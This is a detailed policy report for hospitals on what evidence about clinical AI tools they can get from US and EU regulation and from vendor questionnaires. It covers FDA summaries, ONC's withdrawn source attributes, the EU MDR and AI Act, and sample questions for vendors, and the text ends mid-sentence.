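The FDA sees the developer's full submission, but a hospital starts with the public summary. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker and colleagues reviewed these summaries for 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated explicitly that there had been none for another 24%.

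Among the 505 devices with a study, 38% had a retrospective one, which uses existing data. Only 8% had a prospective study, which collects data after the study begins, and 2% had a randomised one. Results by sex were available for 29% of the 505 devices (about 16% of all 903), and results by age group for 23% (about 13% of all 903). A children's hospital or a geriatric service will therefore seldom find results for its patients' age group in the public file.

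*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) covers a wider set of items in the summaries of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. The summaries gave no study design for 47% of devices, no training sample size for 53% and no demographic information for 96%. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had data on patient outcomes. Training sample size is the least useful of these items to a buyer, because a model trained on a million scans can still fail on patients unlike those in the training set.

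Later summaries are only slightly more detailed. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 items about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. It rose by less than one point after 2021, when the FDA and its foreign counterparts published principles for good machine-learning practice.

These counts measure disclosure, so they understate how much testing developers did. A developer may have given the FDA subgroup results that never reached the summary. A hospital can often obtain those results at little cost to the vendor, since the study already exists. But Windecker and colleagues found that 24% of devices had an explicit statement that there was no clinical performance study. A buyer who wants clinical evidence for one of those devices has to persuade the vendor to produce some.

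In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or about 6%. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Most of the recalls involved devices without reported clinical validation. Lin and colleagues found a similar rate in their older sample, where 113 recalls affected 40 of 691 devices.

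A recall can be as minor as a software correction, and most do not mean that a patient was harmed. The link between recalls and missing validation is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because publicly traded companies made about half of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Large companies probably sell to more hospitals, so their faults are more likely to be found, and they may be quicker to report them. Even so, the early timing of recalls gives hospitals a reason to check the recall database shortly before signing and to be more cautious about devices that have been on sale for only a few months.

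### The 31 source attributes

For predictive AI inside the health record, the most useful federal requirement came from ONC. Its certification programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals reported having certified health record software, so certification works much like a purchase requirement that almost every hospital imposes.

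ONC used this power in a rule known as HTI-1, which it published in January 2024. The criterion appears in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025). From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", in effect a model card with fixed headings. Nonalgorithmic describes what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
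- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed;
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they had to disclose their risk-management practices publicly. They also had to review this information every year and give ONC more detailed records on request. Users could revise the attributes and send structured feedback on a tool.

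The rule had two large gaps. First, it covered only tools that the record developer supplied. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it did not cover predictive tools that customers built themselves or installed outside the certified software. Record developers supply much of hospitals' predictive AI, so the rule still reached many tools, but a start-up selling a competing sepsis alert could avoid it.

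Second, a developer could meet the requirement by stating that it had no information on external validation. A buyer could then see that the evidence was missing, which is better than silence, but the developer did not have to test its model at another hospital. The cybersecurity form for devices had the same weakness.

### Why ONC removed the requirement

ONC finalised a second rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026, which removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duty. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The duties therefore still apply in early December, and a hospital can save copies of the current attributes before vendors are allowed to remove them.

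The AI provisions are a small part of HTI-5. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revised seven and kept 39. The decision-support criterion is one of the seven revised, and it remains without its transparency requirements. The $1.55 billion in the title is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. It covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the source attributes alone cost developers.

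ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, set out its reasoning at length in the proposed rule of December 2025 (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It argued first that hardly anyone used the information. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute, or that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

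This argument is weak when applied to hospital purchasing. A committee that reads a model card and rejects a product has no reason to say so publicly, so public evidence would be scarce even if committees read the cards often. The attributes had also been available for only about a year when ONC wrote this. The argument is stronger when applied to bedside use, because a clinician with a sick patient will rarely stop to read about training data.

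ONC's second argument was that the expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024 it estimated that transparency would lead hospitals to choose more accurate models, and that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025 it knew of no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated AI. Here too it had allowed very little time, since hospitals replace such models slowly and researchers need a year or more to study the results.

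The other practical reasons were cost and overlap. Developers complained that the criterion was expensive, partly because they had to support predictive tools using any item in a national data standard, including the type of a patient's telephone number. ONC could have fixed this by shortening the list of items, as it had proposed. Developers also objected that firms outside the certification programme could sell similar AI without the same oversight. This was unfair, but extending the duty to those firms would also have fixed it. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC took the position in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

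Politics mattered too. ASTP/ONC cited President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which told agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's revoked AI order. But ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before the revoked order was issued.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams needed the attributes, and that bedside clinicians had never been the main readers. These teams, they said, could consult the attributes before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's account with the tool's performance. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

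The commenters' argument is stronger, although there is little direct evidence for it. Such readers existed, since most hospitals using predictive AI had a committee to evaluate it. At least one guide, *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* in an online handbook on clinical AI, made the attributes a required item in its intake checklist and warned that a vendor unable to supply them was breaking federal certification rules. None of this shows how many committees read the attributes or how often they rejected a product as a result.

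ONC accepted a similar argument about another part of HTI-5. It had proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that healthcare providers feared they would have to verify these features themselves. Small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to secure such features by contract, and they have no more power to secure a validation report.

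The EHR Association (2026), the record developers' trade group, stated that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and that the changes would help both developers and healthcare providers. ONC predicts in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that cheaper certification will bring in more competitors and so give providers more choice. That may help a hospital shopping for a new record system, but it will do little for one that wants better evidence about an alert in the system it already has.

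For a while, hospitals may lose less information than the change in law would lead them to expect. Record vendors have already compiled the attributes for their current models, so continuing to share them takes little work. New models and new versions are the greater concern, because the vendor will have to do new work that no federal rule requires. Hospitals can write the 31 attributes into their purchase terms, but unless they agree on common wording, each will have to ask separately.

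### What remains for software that is not a device

ONC's argument about overlap is least convincing for decision-support software that the device rules don't cover. In January 2026 the FDA decided to regulate less of this software. In October ONC withdrew its own requirements, partly because it considered safety the FDA's job. From December 28, a record vendor will therefore have no federal duty to disclose validation results for a predictive tool that qualifies for the FDA's exemption.

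Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include almost every hospital. In a 2024 rule, the Department of Health and Human Services applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, even if the FDA does not regulate it.

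Since May 1, 2025, this rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. For each such tool, they must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity, but its decision did not cover the provisions on decision tools. ONC was still relying on the nondiscrimination rule in October 2026.

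These duties fall on the hospital, and the developer does not have to provide the information needed to meet them. The source attributes had helped, because they included whether a model used characteristics such as race, sex and age. From December 28 the hospital will no longer have a federal right to get this information from its record vendor, though its duty remains. It will have to ask, and if the vendor refuses, the hospital would find it hard to show that it made reasonable efforts.

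A list of inputs is also an incomplete test for discrimination. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that did not use race but predicted patients' future healthcare costs as a measure of their needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. The general ban on discrimination covers such a tool, but a hospital would discover the problem only by comparing results between groups. The rule also does not require anyone to show that a tool is accurate, so a sepsis alert that misses most cases in every group might raise no concern.

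Consumer protection law offers a further check, usually after the sale. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, it must explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it uses in marketing, or have an independent auditor support the claim. This gives other vendors a reason to be careful with the figures they publish, but they can also avoid the risk by not publishing any.

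## Checking what European Union rules have already made the developer produce

Two European Union (EU) laws require developers to produce safety evidence for hospital AI. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021 and covers software with a medical purpose. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for most AI that is a medical device, but these start only in August 2028. A hospital buying in December 2026 can therefore expect the evidence that the MDR requires, but it will have to ask for most of what the AI Act will later make compulsory.

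Both laws put most duties on the company that sells the product under its own name, even if another firm built the underlying model. That company is usually the developer. The MDR calls it the manufacturer and the AI Act calls it the provider.

### How Rule 11 classifies software

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its developer intends it for purposes such as the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. The MDR has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision-support software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. A sepsis alert that is exempt from FDA review may therefore need a CE mark in Europe. The MDR usually does not cover a scribe that only transcribes and formats a conversation, or a chat assistant sold without a medical purpose. However, the AI Act places separate documentation duties on the developers of general-purpose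 models.

Rule 11, in an annex to the MDR, sorts software mainly by the harm that could follow from a decision based on it.

| What the software is for | Class | Notified body needed |
|---|---|---|
| Informing decisions on diagnosis or treatment that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III | Yes |
| Informing decisions that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | IIb | Yes |
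| Informing other decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| Monitoring vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb | Yes |
| Monitoring other bodily processes | IIa | Yes |
| Anything else | I | No |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. For class I software, the developer checks its own file and applies the CE mark itself. Under the AI Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if the device needs a notified body. A developer therefore has two reasons to prefer class I, and it can improve its chances of that classification by wording the intended use modestly.

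Software that marks possible nodules and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays belongs at least in class IIa, because radiologists would use the marks to reach a diagnosis. Class IIb is the better fit, because a missed collapsed lung can seriously harm a patient within hours. A developer could still argue that IIa is enough because a radiologist reads every image anyway.

Buyers also need to know which rules a product's CE mark rests on. Before 2021, much diagnostic software was in class I, and its developers certified it themselves. Transitional rules let developers keep selling these products until the end of 2028 if they applied for an MDR certificate in time and do not significantly change the design or intended use. A four-digit number beside the CE mark identifies the notified body. If an X-ray tool has no number, probably nobody outside the company has assessed it.

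### The clinical evaluation and the notified body

The most useful document under the MDR is the clinical evaluation report. The developer first writes a plan stating the intended patients, the expected benefits and how it will measure them. It then gathers clinical data from the literature, its own studies or a device it can show is equivalent. It judges the quality of these data, runs new studies where they fall short, and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

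European guidance from 2020 divides software evaluation into the same three parts as the guidance the FDA withdrew in January 2026. For the chest X-ray tool, the developer must show that the signs the software looks for indicate a collapsed lung, that the software detects them reliably, and that its output is clinically useful for the intended patients.

The developer has to specify and justify how much clinical evidence is enough. The MDR requires a clinical investigation (a study that tests the device on people) only for class III and implantable devices, and it exempts some of those. A class IIb X-ray tool can therefore get its certificate with results on stored images, as many tools do in the United States.

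The notified body audits the developer's quality management system and reviews technical files. It writes its own assessment of the clinical evaluation and can demand further tests. But it does not have to read every file before issuing a certificate. In class IIb it must review the file for at least one representative product from each group of similar devices, and in class IIa for at least one from each broader category. If a developer sells five similar X-ray tools, the notified body may have read the file for only one of them. The notified body reviews more files in later years and audits the company annually, and the certificate needs renewal at least every five years.

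Notified bodies may also differ in how strict they are. In its *Proposal for a Regulation*, the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, wants certification to be predictable and consistent across notified bodies. Since developers choose and pay their notified body, a buyer should not assume that two certificates reflect equally close scrutiny.

### What the CE mark certifies and which documents a hospital can see

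By applying the CE mark, the developer declares that the product meets the MDR's safety and performance requirements for its intended use. For products in class IIa and above, a notified body has certified that the developer's quality management system and a sample of its technical files support this declaration. The mark does not mean that the product beats its competitors, improves patient outcomes or works on a particular hospital's patients.

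Less information is public in the EU than in the United States. The FDA publishes a summary for nearly every AI device it clears, but the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. For the X-ray tool, the public information is an entry in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, which identifies the product, its class and its certificate. If the developer also sells the tool in the United States, a European hospital can often learn more from the FDA's summary, though it should check that the version and intended use are the same.

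The developer also has to supply instructions for use that state the intended purpose, the patients and users, the expected benefits, the device's performance characteristics and the remaining risks. "Performance characteristics" is a loose term, and a developer might meet the requirement with one accuracy figure. Vendors normally provide the declaration of conformity and the certificate on request.

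The clinical evaluation report, the risk analysis, the test reports and the periodic safety reports stay in the technical file, which the notified body and the authorities can inspect. The developer updates the periodic safety reports every year for a class IIb device and at least every two years for a class IIa device. A hospital has no right to these documents, but the developer can share them, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

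### How much evidence developers have published

Because so much stays in the file, journal articles have been buyers' main independent source of evidence on CE-marked AI. In 2020, researchers found peer-reviewed papers for 36 of 100 radiology products and evidence beyond feasibility and accuracy for 18. By March 2023, those shares had risen to 66% and 31%, according to the follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues.

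The number of papers grew from 237 to 639, but their design did not improve to the same extent. The share of studies using several hospitals rose from 30% to 41%, while the share of prospective studies stayed low, at 19% and then 16%. The MDR took effect between the two counts and may have encouraged more studies, although some products were still on sale under the older rules. The count stops in March 2023, so the evidence may be better now.

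The products without a peer-reviewed paper were still legally on sale, because the MDR does not require publication. A hospital considering one of them has to obtain the clinical evaluation report or buy without seeing the evidence.

Developers' public documents do not supply the missing information. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored what was publicly available on 14 CE-marked radiology products. The median score was 29% of the maximum, and the highest was 61%. Details of the training data and the limits of safe use were often missing, and a buyer needs both to judge whether a tool suits its patients.

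### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act should correct part of this, because some of its duties end in information that the developer must give the hospital.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What the hospital receives |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the result | Known circumstances that create risks, in the instructions |
| Data governance | Check the origin, labelling, gaps and possible biases of the data | A description of the data, where appropriate |
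| Technical documentation | Record the design, training and testing | Nothing automatically |
| Accuracy and robustness | Test the system against suitable measures | The accuracy levels and the measures used |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand and override it | The oversight features and an explanation of them |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically | The logs under the hospital's control |
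| Monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Nothing automatically |

The accuracy duty is the most valuable of these to a purchaser. The developer must declare the level of accuracy that it tested and that the hospital can expect, along with any known circumstances that could change it. For the chest X-ray tool, the developer might have to disclose that sensitivity is lower on images from portable machines. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of patients, but only "when appropriate". A developer could use that qualification to omit results by age or sex, so the new instructions may still lack some of the information missing from today's public files.

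The data requirements are demanding, but hospitals mostly can't see how they were met. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the developer intends the system for. Where necessary, the notified body can have full access to the data sets. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run suitable tests itself, and as a last resort it can examine the trained model. These checks could produce the most independent evidence in the process, but the results stay in the file unless the developer releases them.

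The Act creates a public database of high-risk AI, but medical devices only have to be in it if they also fall under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes triaging emergency patients but not reading X-rays.

### The hospital's duties as deployer

A hospital that uses high-risk AI is a "deployer" and has duties of its own. It must:

- use the system according to the instructions;
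- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell staff and their representatives before introducing the system at work.

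These duties give the hospital reasons to demand better evidence before it signs. It cannot notice that the X-ray tool has started missing collapsed lungs unless it knows how many the tool should find, and it cannot check its input data without knowing which scanners and patients the developer tested the tool on. Most of these duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Hospitals already have a weaker duty, covering AI of every kind, to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level.

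A hospital can also become the provider, with all the developer's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes other AI for a high-risk use. The original developer must then share technical documentation and known failure modes with the hospital and give it access for testing, unless the developer has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that adapts a chat assistant to read X-rays against the vendor's terms could therefore take on the developer's duties without access to the developer's evidence.

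### What changed in 2026

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both laws. The amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on July 27, 2026. They delay the high-risk duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product laws already cover them |
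| December 2, 2027 | Duties start for the separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency triage |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already on sale |

Lawmakers gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A developer that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports only one such standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. Others were still in development, so a developer preparing now cannot rely on an agreed test for accuracy or data quality.

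Medical devices are still subject to the AI Act's requirements for now. The Act divides product laws into two sections. Products under Section A laws, including medical devices, have to meet the requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B laws, and each sector's own law is supposed to add the rest. In March 2026 the European Parliament wanted to move medical devices to Section B, but the final text moved only machinery.

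The Commission can still limit the requirements where a product law gives equal or higher protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. This power covers the developer's instructions and accuracy declarations, so its use matters to buyers. For example, the Commission could conclude that the MDR's provision on "performance characteristics" already gives enough protection. It cannot use this power to reduce the hospital's duties as deployer.

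An exemption for existing products may delay the new evidence for longer than the official dates suggest. If a developer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This rewards developers for launching early and leaving the design unchanged, even when retraining might help patients. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but the regulation does not make clear whether public hospitals count as public authorities.

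The revision of the MDR itself is not yet law, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The public health committee had adopted its position by December 3, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal.

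This proposal would again move medical devices to Section B. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would also amend the annex that contains Rule 11. If the final wording puts more software in class I, fewer products will need a notified body, and the products that no longer need one will stop counting as high-risk AI.

### The dispute over overlapping rules

The industry accepts most of the AI Act's requirements but wants to meet them within the device rules. Olbrechts, who works for the trade association MedTech Europe, argues for this in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (2026). A developer of cancer-detection software for pathologists already has to show clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. In Olbrechts's view, a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a check that matters to patients, and would assess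 the AI's risks outside their clinical context.

*Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an official evaluation found the device rules were already causing unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. Such costs could drive good products from small developers off the market. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) goes further than the trade association, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk AI in general. On this view, the omnibus allowed more time but changed little of substance.

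Critics fear that moving the duties would weaken them. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the non-profit Health Action International, objects that devices in Section B would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks and so have a commercial interest in the outcome, as do MedTech Europe's members, who would benefit from avoiding them. Olbrechts concedes that a move could leave it unclear for a time which rules apply, and wants the Commission to write specific AI requirements into the MDR quickly.

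Under the European Union's amended text, the developer follows the usual device procedure, and the notified body assesses the AI requirements as part of it. The developer can also combine its quality systems. This weakens the argument about a separate procedure, though the developer still faces extra documentation, missing standards and a shortage of qualified assessors.

The accuracy declarations and deployer duties would no longer apply directly after a move to Section B, so a hospital's main concern is whether they would be kept in some other form. Machinery is a possible model. The Commission must write the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on instructions and accuracy, into the machinery rules by August 2028, but the deployer's duties are not among the articles it must reflect. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, hospitals would probably still receive the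 accuracy figures, but their duty to monitor the AI would need another legal basis.

### What the hospital holds after buying a chest X-ray tool

Suppose the developer first sold the class IIb chest X-ray tool in 2025 and the hospital buys it in December 2026. The last column shows what would change for a new tool that came under the AI Act, as it now stands, after August 2028.

| Document | Purchase in December 2026 | New tool after August 2028 |
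|---|---|---|
| EUDAMED entry | Public | Public |
| Declaration of conformity and certificate | Usually on request | Same, but also covering the AI Act |
| Instructions for use | Intended use, patients, general performance and remaining risks | Also accuracy measures, conditions that affect them and oversight features |
| Usage logs | If the product has them and the vendor agrees | Logs under the hospital's control |
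| Clinical evaluation report | Only if the developer shares it | Only if the developer shares it |
| Notified body's assessment | Only if the developer shares it | Only if the developer shares it |
| Detailed training and test data records | Only if the developer shares them | A description in the instructions where appropriate |
| Periodic safety reports | Only if the developer shares them | Only if the developer shares them |

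As a hypothetical example, the instructions might give a sensitivity of 92% for collapsed lungs without describing the test images. If all the images came from patients standing up in a radiology department, that figure would be a poor guide to the tool's performance in intensive care, where patients usually lie down and a collapsed lung is harder to see. The clinical evaluation report should describe the images, so the hospital should ask for it, along with separate results on portable X-rays. If the developer has no such results, the hospital can either ask it to run that test or use the tool only on patients like those in the original study.

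## Writing the questions put to vendors

Once a hospital knows what evidence a vendor has already produced to comply with the rules, it has to ask the vendor for the rest. Several organisations have written question sets for this purpose. They differ mainly in whether a vendor can answer with a paragraph or has to hand over a document that may take months to produce.

### What the main question sets make a vendor produce

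The Health AI Partnership, which a team at Duke University coordinates, published its AI Vendor Disclosure Framework in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* lists five domains in which vendors should disclose information:

- what the system does, and for whom;
- how well it performs, with its possible biases, risks and regulatory status;
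- how the vendor protects, reuses and keeps data;
- what it takes to install the system, including the total cost;
- what support, monitoring and maintenance the vendor will provide afterwards.

Mark Sendak, who helped develop the framework, argued that a model card gives clinicians a useful overview but buyers need far more detail. Sendak runs a company building a marketplace for healthcare AI, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals choose products. But the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies, reached a similar view of its own model card. CHAI's *How transparency can accelerate responsible AI adoption* reports that hospital teams found the card a good starting point but also needed to know about monitoring, incident response, vendor governance and data stewardship.

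The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide has a much longer list, with seven questions for the hospital's own staff, 25 general questions for vendors and 69 for vendors about AI. For only 15 of those 69 does the vendor have to provide something, such as a hazard analysis or the results of a bias assessment or clinical study. Vendors can answer the others with a description, an explanation or a confirmation. The list has no direct question about who ran the validation study or how many patients were in it. A vendor could therefore complete most of the list without making clear that it had tested the model only on its own data.

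By contrast, a developer fills in CHAI's card once and can show it to every buyer. CHAI (2024) designed the draft around the federal source attributes that ONC is now removing. The card has separate boxes for usefulness, fairness and safety. In each box, the developer gives a measure, the result, the type of test and a description of the test data. However, the developer chooses which measure to report.

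The example is a card for Aidoc's software that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Aidoc reports a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 94.8% on 220 scans from five American sites. It also gives a 95% confidence interval for each figure, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the result. The interval for sensitivity is 90.4% to 98.9%.

These numbers fit a test set of 104 scans with bleeding, of which the software flagged 100, and 116 without, of which it wrongly flagged six. Nearly half of the test scans therefore showed bleeding. If only 5% of head scans at the buyer's hospital did, the software would correctly flag about 48 of every 1,000 scans and wrongly flag about 49, so about half of its alerts would be false. The card lists positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, as an endpoint of the study but gives no figure for it.

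The other boxes are less useful. Under safety, Aidoc reports that the software sends an alert in 34 seconds on average, compared with 268 for the predicate. Speed matters in an emergency, but it is unrelated to which bleeds the software misses. Under known biases, Aidoc wrote "None", although the card also lists the patients' race as unavailable. Aidoc found no significant difference in performance by age, gender or location, but 104 scans with bleeding are too few to rule out a sizeable one. CHAI labelled the example as still under review. Staff from Aidoc, Microsoft and Oracle helped write the template, along with staff from Mayo Clinic and other health systems.

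CHAI also worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, on guidance for the responsible use of AI, published in September 2025. The guidance is voluntary and written for hospitals. It recommends, for example, that they assess tools for risk and bias and monitor them in use. A vendor has to produce evidence only if a hospital requires it. CHAI has since released more detailed governance playbooks. According to HIT Consultant, a trade site, early standards relied too heavily on the money and technical resources of leading academic centres.

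England relies more on required documents. NHS buyers use a standard form, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which covers clinical safety, data protection, security, interoperability and usability. For clinical safety, the developer has to supply the documents required by DCB0129, a standard for makers of health software. These include a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the developer has done about it, and a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

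A developer can complete the DTAC without giving a sensitivity figure, so an NHS hospital has to look elsewhere for evidence of accuracy. NHS England's *AI buyer's guide assessment template* (2022), which began at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, has detailed questions about the alarm threshold, the predictive values, whether the validation was internal or external, and how the product compares with current practice. But hospital staff fill in the template themselves, so it leads to new evidence only if they ask the vendor for figures they cannot find.

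### Answers in prose and documents that must exist

If a hospital asks an AI scribe company how it keeps patients safe, the company can write a truthful reply in a minute, saying that a clinician checks every note.

A hazard log takes much longer. The company has to think through particular failures, such as a note that leaves out a drug allergy because two people were talking at once. It then has to consider what could follow (a doctor prescribes the drug), how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. If the risk is too high, the company adds a control, such as having the software compare the draft with the allergies on record and highlight any difference. It then has to test the control and rate the remaining risk. "A clinician checks every note" can still go in the log as a control, but the company needs evidence that clinicians notice missing allergies. Under DCB0129, a clinician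 with training in risk management also has to approve the work.

Other common questions can be replaced in the same way.

| Question a vendor can answer in prose | Document to require instead | Work the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| How do you keep patients safe? | Hazard log and safety case | Identify failures, add controls and test them |
| Have you validated the model? | Protocol and full report of an external study | Obtain another hospital's data and run the study |
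| How do you address bias? | Results table by patient group | Find enough patients in each group and compare results |
| Do you monitor performance? | Latest monitoring report | Collect outcomes from hospitals using the product |

Requiring these documents changes a developer's work mainly because they take effort to produce. The developer cannot write a results table without running a test, whereas a competent sales team can write a good paragraph about fairness whether or not anyone has measured it. A list from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York, includes the question "What populations has the model been tested on?" The question is sensible, but a vendor could answer it with "a large and diverse population".

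Documents are also easier to check. A results table has a date and a version number. An empty row for patients over 80 shows that the developer has no result for them, a gap that is easy to miss in a paragraph.

Requiring a document does not always lead to new work. The developer of a cleared stroke detector, for example, has probably already run the test and only has to release the report. New work is more likely where no regulator has required the document. Baker Donelson's *Responsible AI in Health Care* cites the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, as describing a large regulatory grey area that includes health record vendors' algorithms and tools that health systems build themselves. Hospitals have the most to gain from requiring documents in that area. They also need someone who can judge a hazard log, because a developer can produce one that is merely paperwork.

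English hospitals have an extra reason to read what developers send them, because a companion standard, DCB0160, requires them to write a safety case for their own use of the software. They need the developer's hazard log to do this, since some controls, such as training or a backup procedure, are the hospital's responsibility.

### What 16 health systems ask

Published frameworks show what experts recommend, but hospitals often write their own forms. Rojas and Lemak, in *Survey Results*, analysed the AI intake forms of 16 health systems. The forms cover both vendors' products and tools the health systems built themselves.

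The Scottsdale Institute's *AI Vendor Intake Forms* (2025) reports that the forms averaged 24 questions, about a quarter of the number in the Council's two vendor lists. Model performance, data privacy and security, and regulatory status were well represented, but only half of the forms included a question about FDA approval. Some forms included questions about equitable access and care, disclosure to patients, and the effect on workflow.

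The lack of a question about the FDA is partly understandable, since a hospital's own tool will seldom have gone through FDA review. For a vendor's product it is a serious omission, because the product's FDA status determines which public documents exist and which uses the FDA has reviewed. Nearly all AI devices have clearance rather than approval, so if a form asks only about "approval", either a yes or a no could mislead the hospital.

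Leaving workflow out of the questions can also affect safety. A correct sepsis alert is of little use if it goes to a nurse who cannot order treatment. A vendor that has studied its alert in use should be able to say who received it, how quickly they responded and how often they ignored it.

The health systems in the study all belong to one membership organisation and all had a form to share, so hospitals in general probably ask vendors less. A form's section on performance metrics might require a table of results or contain only one question about accuracy, so including the section does not guarantee useful answers.

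### Rewriting a vague question

A vendor can honestly answer yes to "Is your model accurate and unbiased?" even if the product is poor. Professional bodies use similar wording. The American College of Cardiology's *AI in Health Care Tool Key Assessment Criteria*, for example, includes "How accurate is the AI-generated output?"

A hospital that asks vendors whether their software is "accurate" or "unbiased" has to name the measure it means, because both words are too loose. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, software that never raises an alarm is right about 95% of them. "Unbiased" is also ambiguous. If an alert has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 90% in two groups of patients, but 5% of the first group and 15% of the second have sepsis, the share of alerts that are correct (the positive predictive value) will be about 26% in the first group and 55% in the second. The vendor can call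 this alert unbiased by quoting sensitivity, while a critic can call it biased by quoting positive predictive value.

A better request for a sepsis alert might read:

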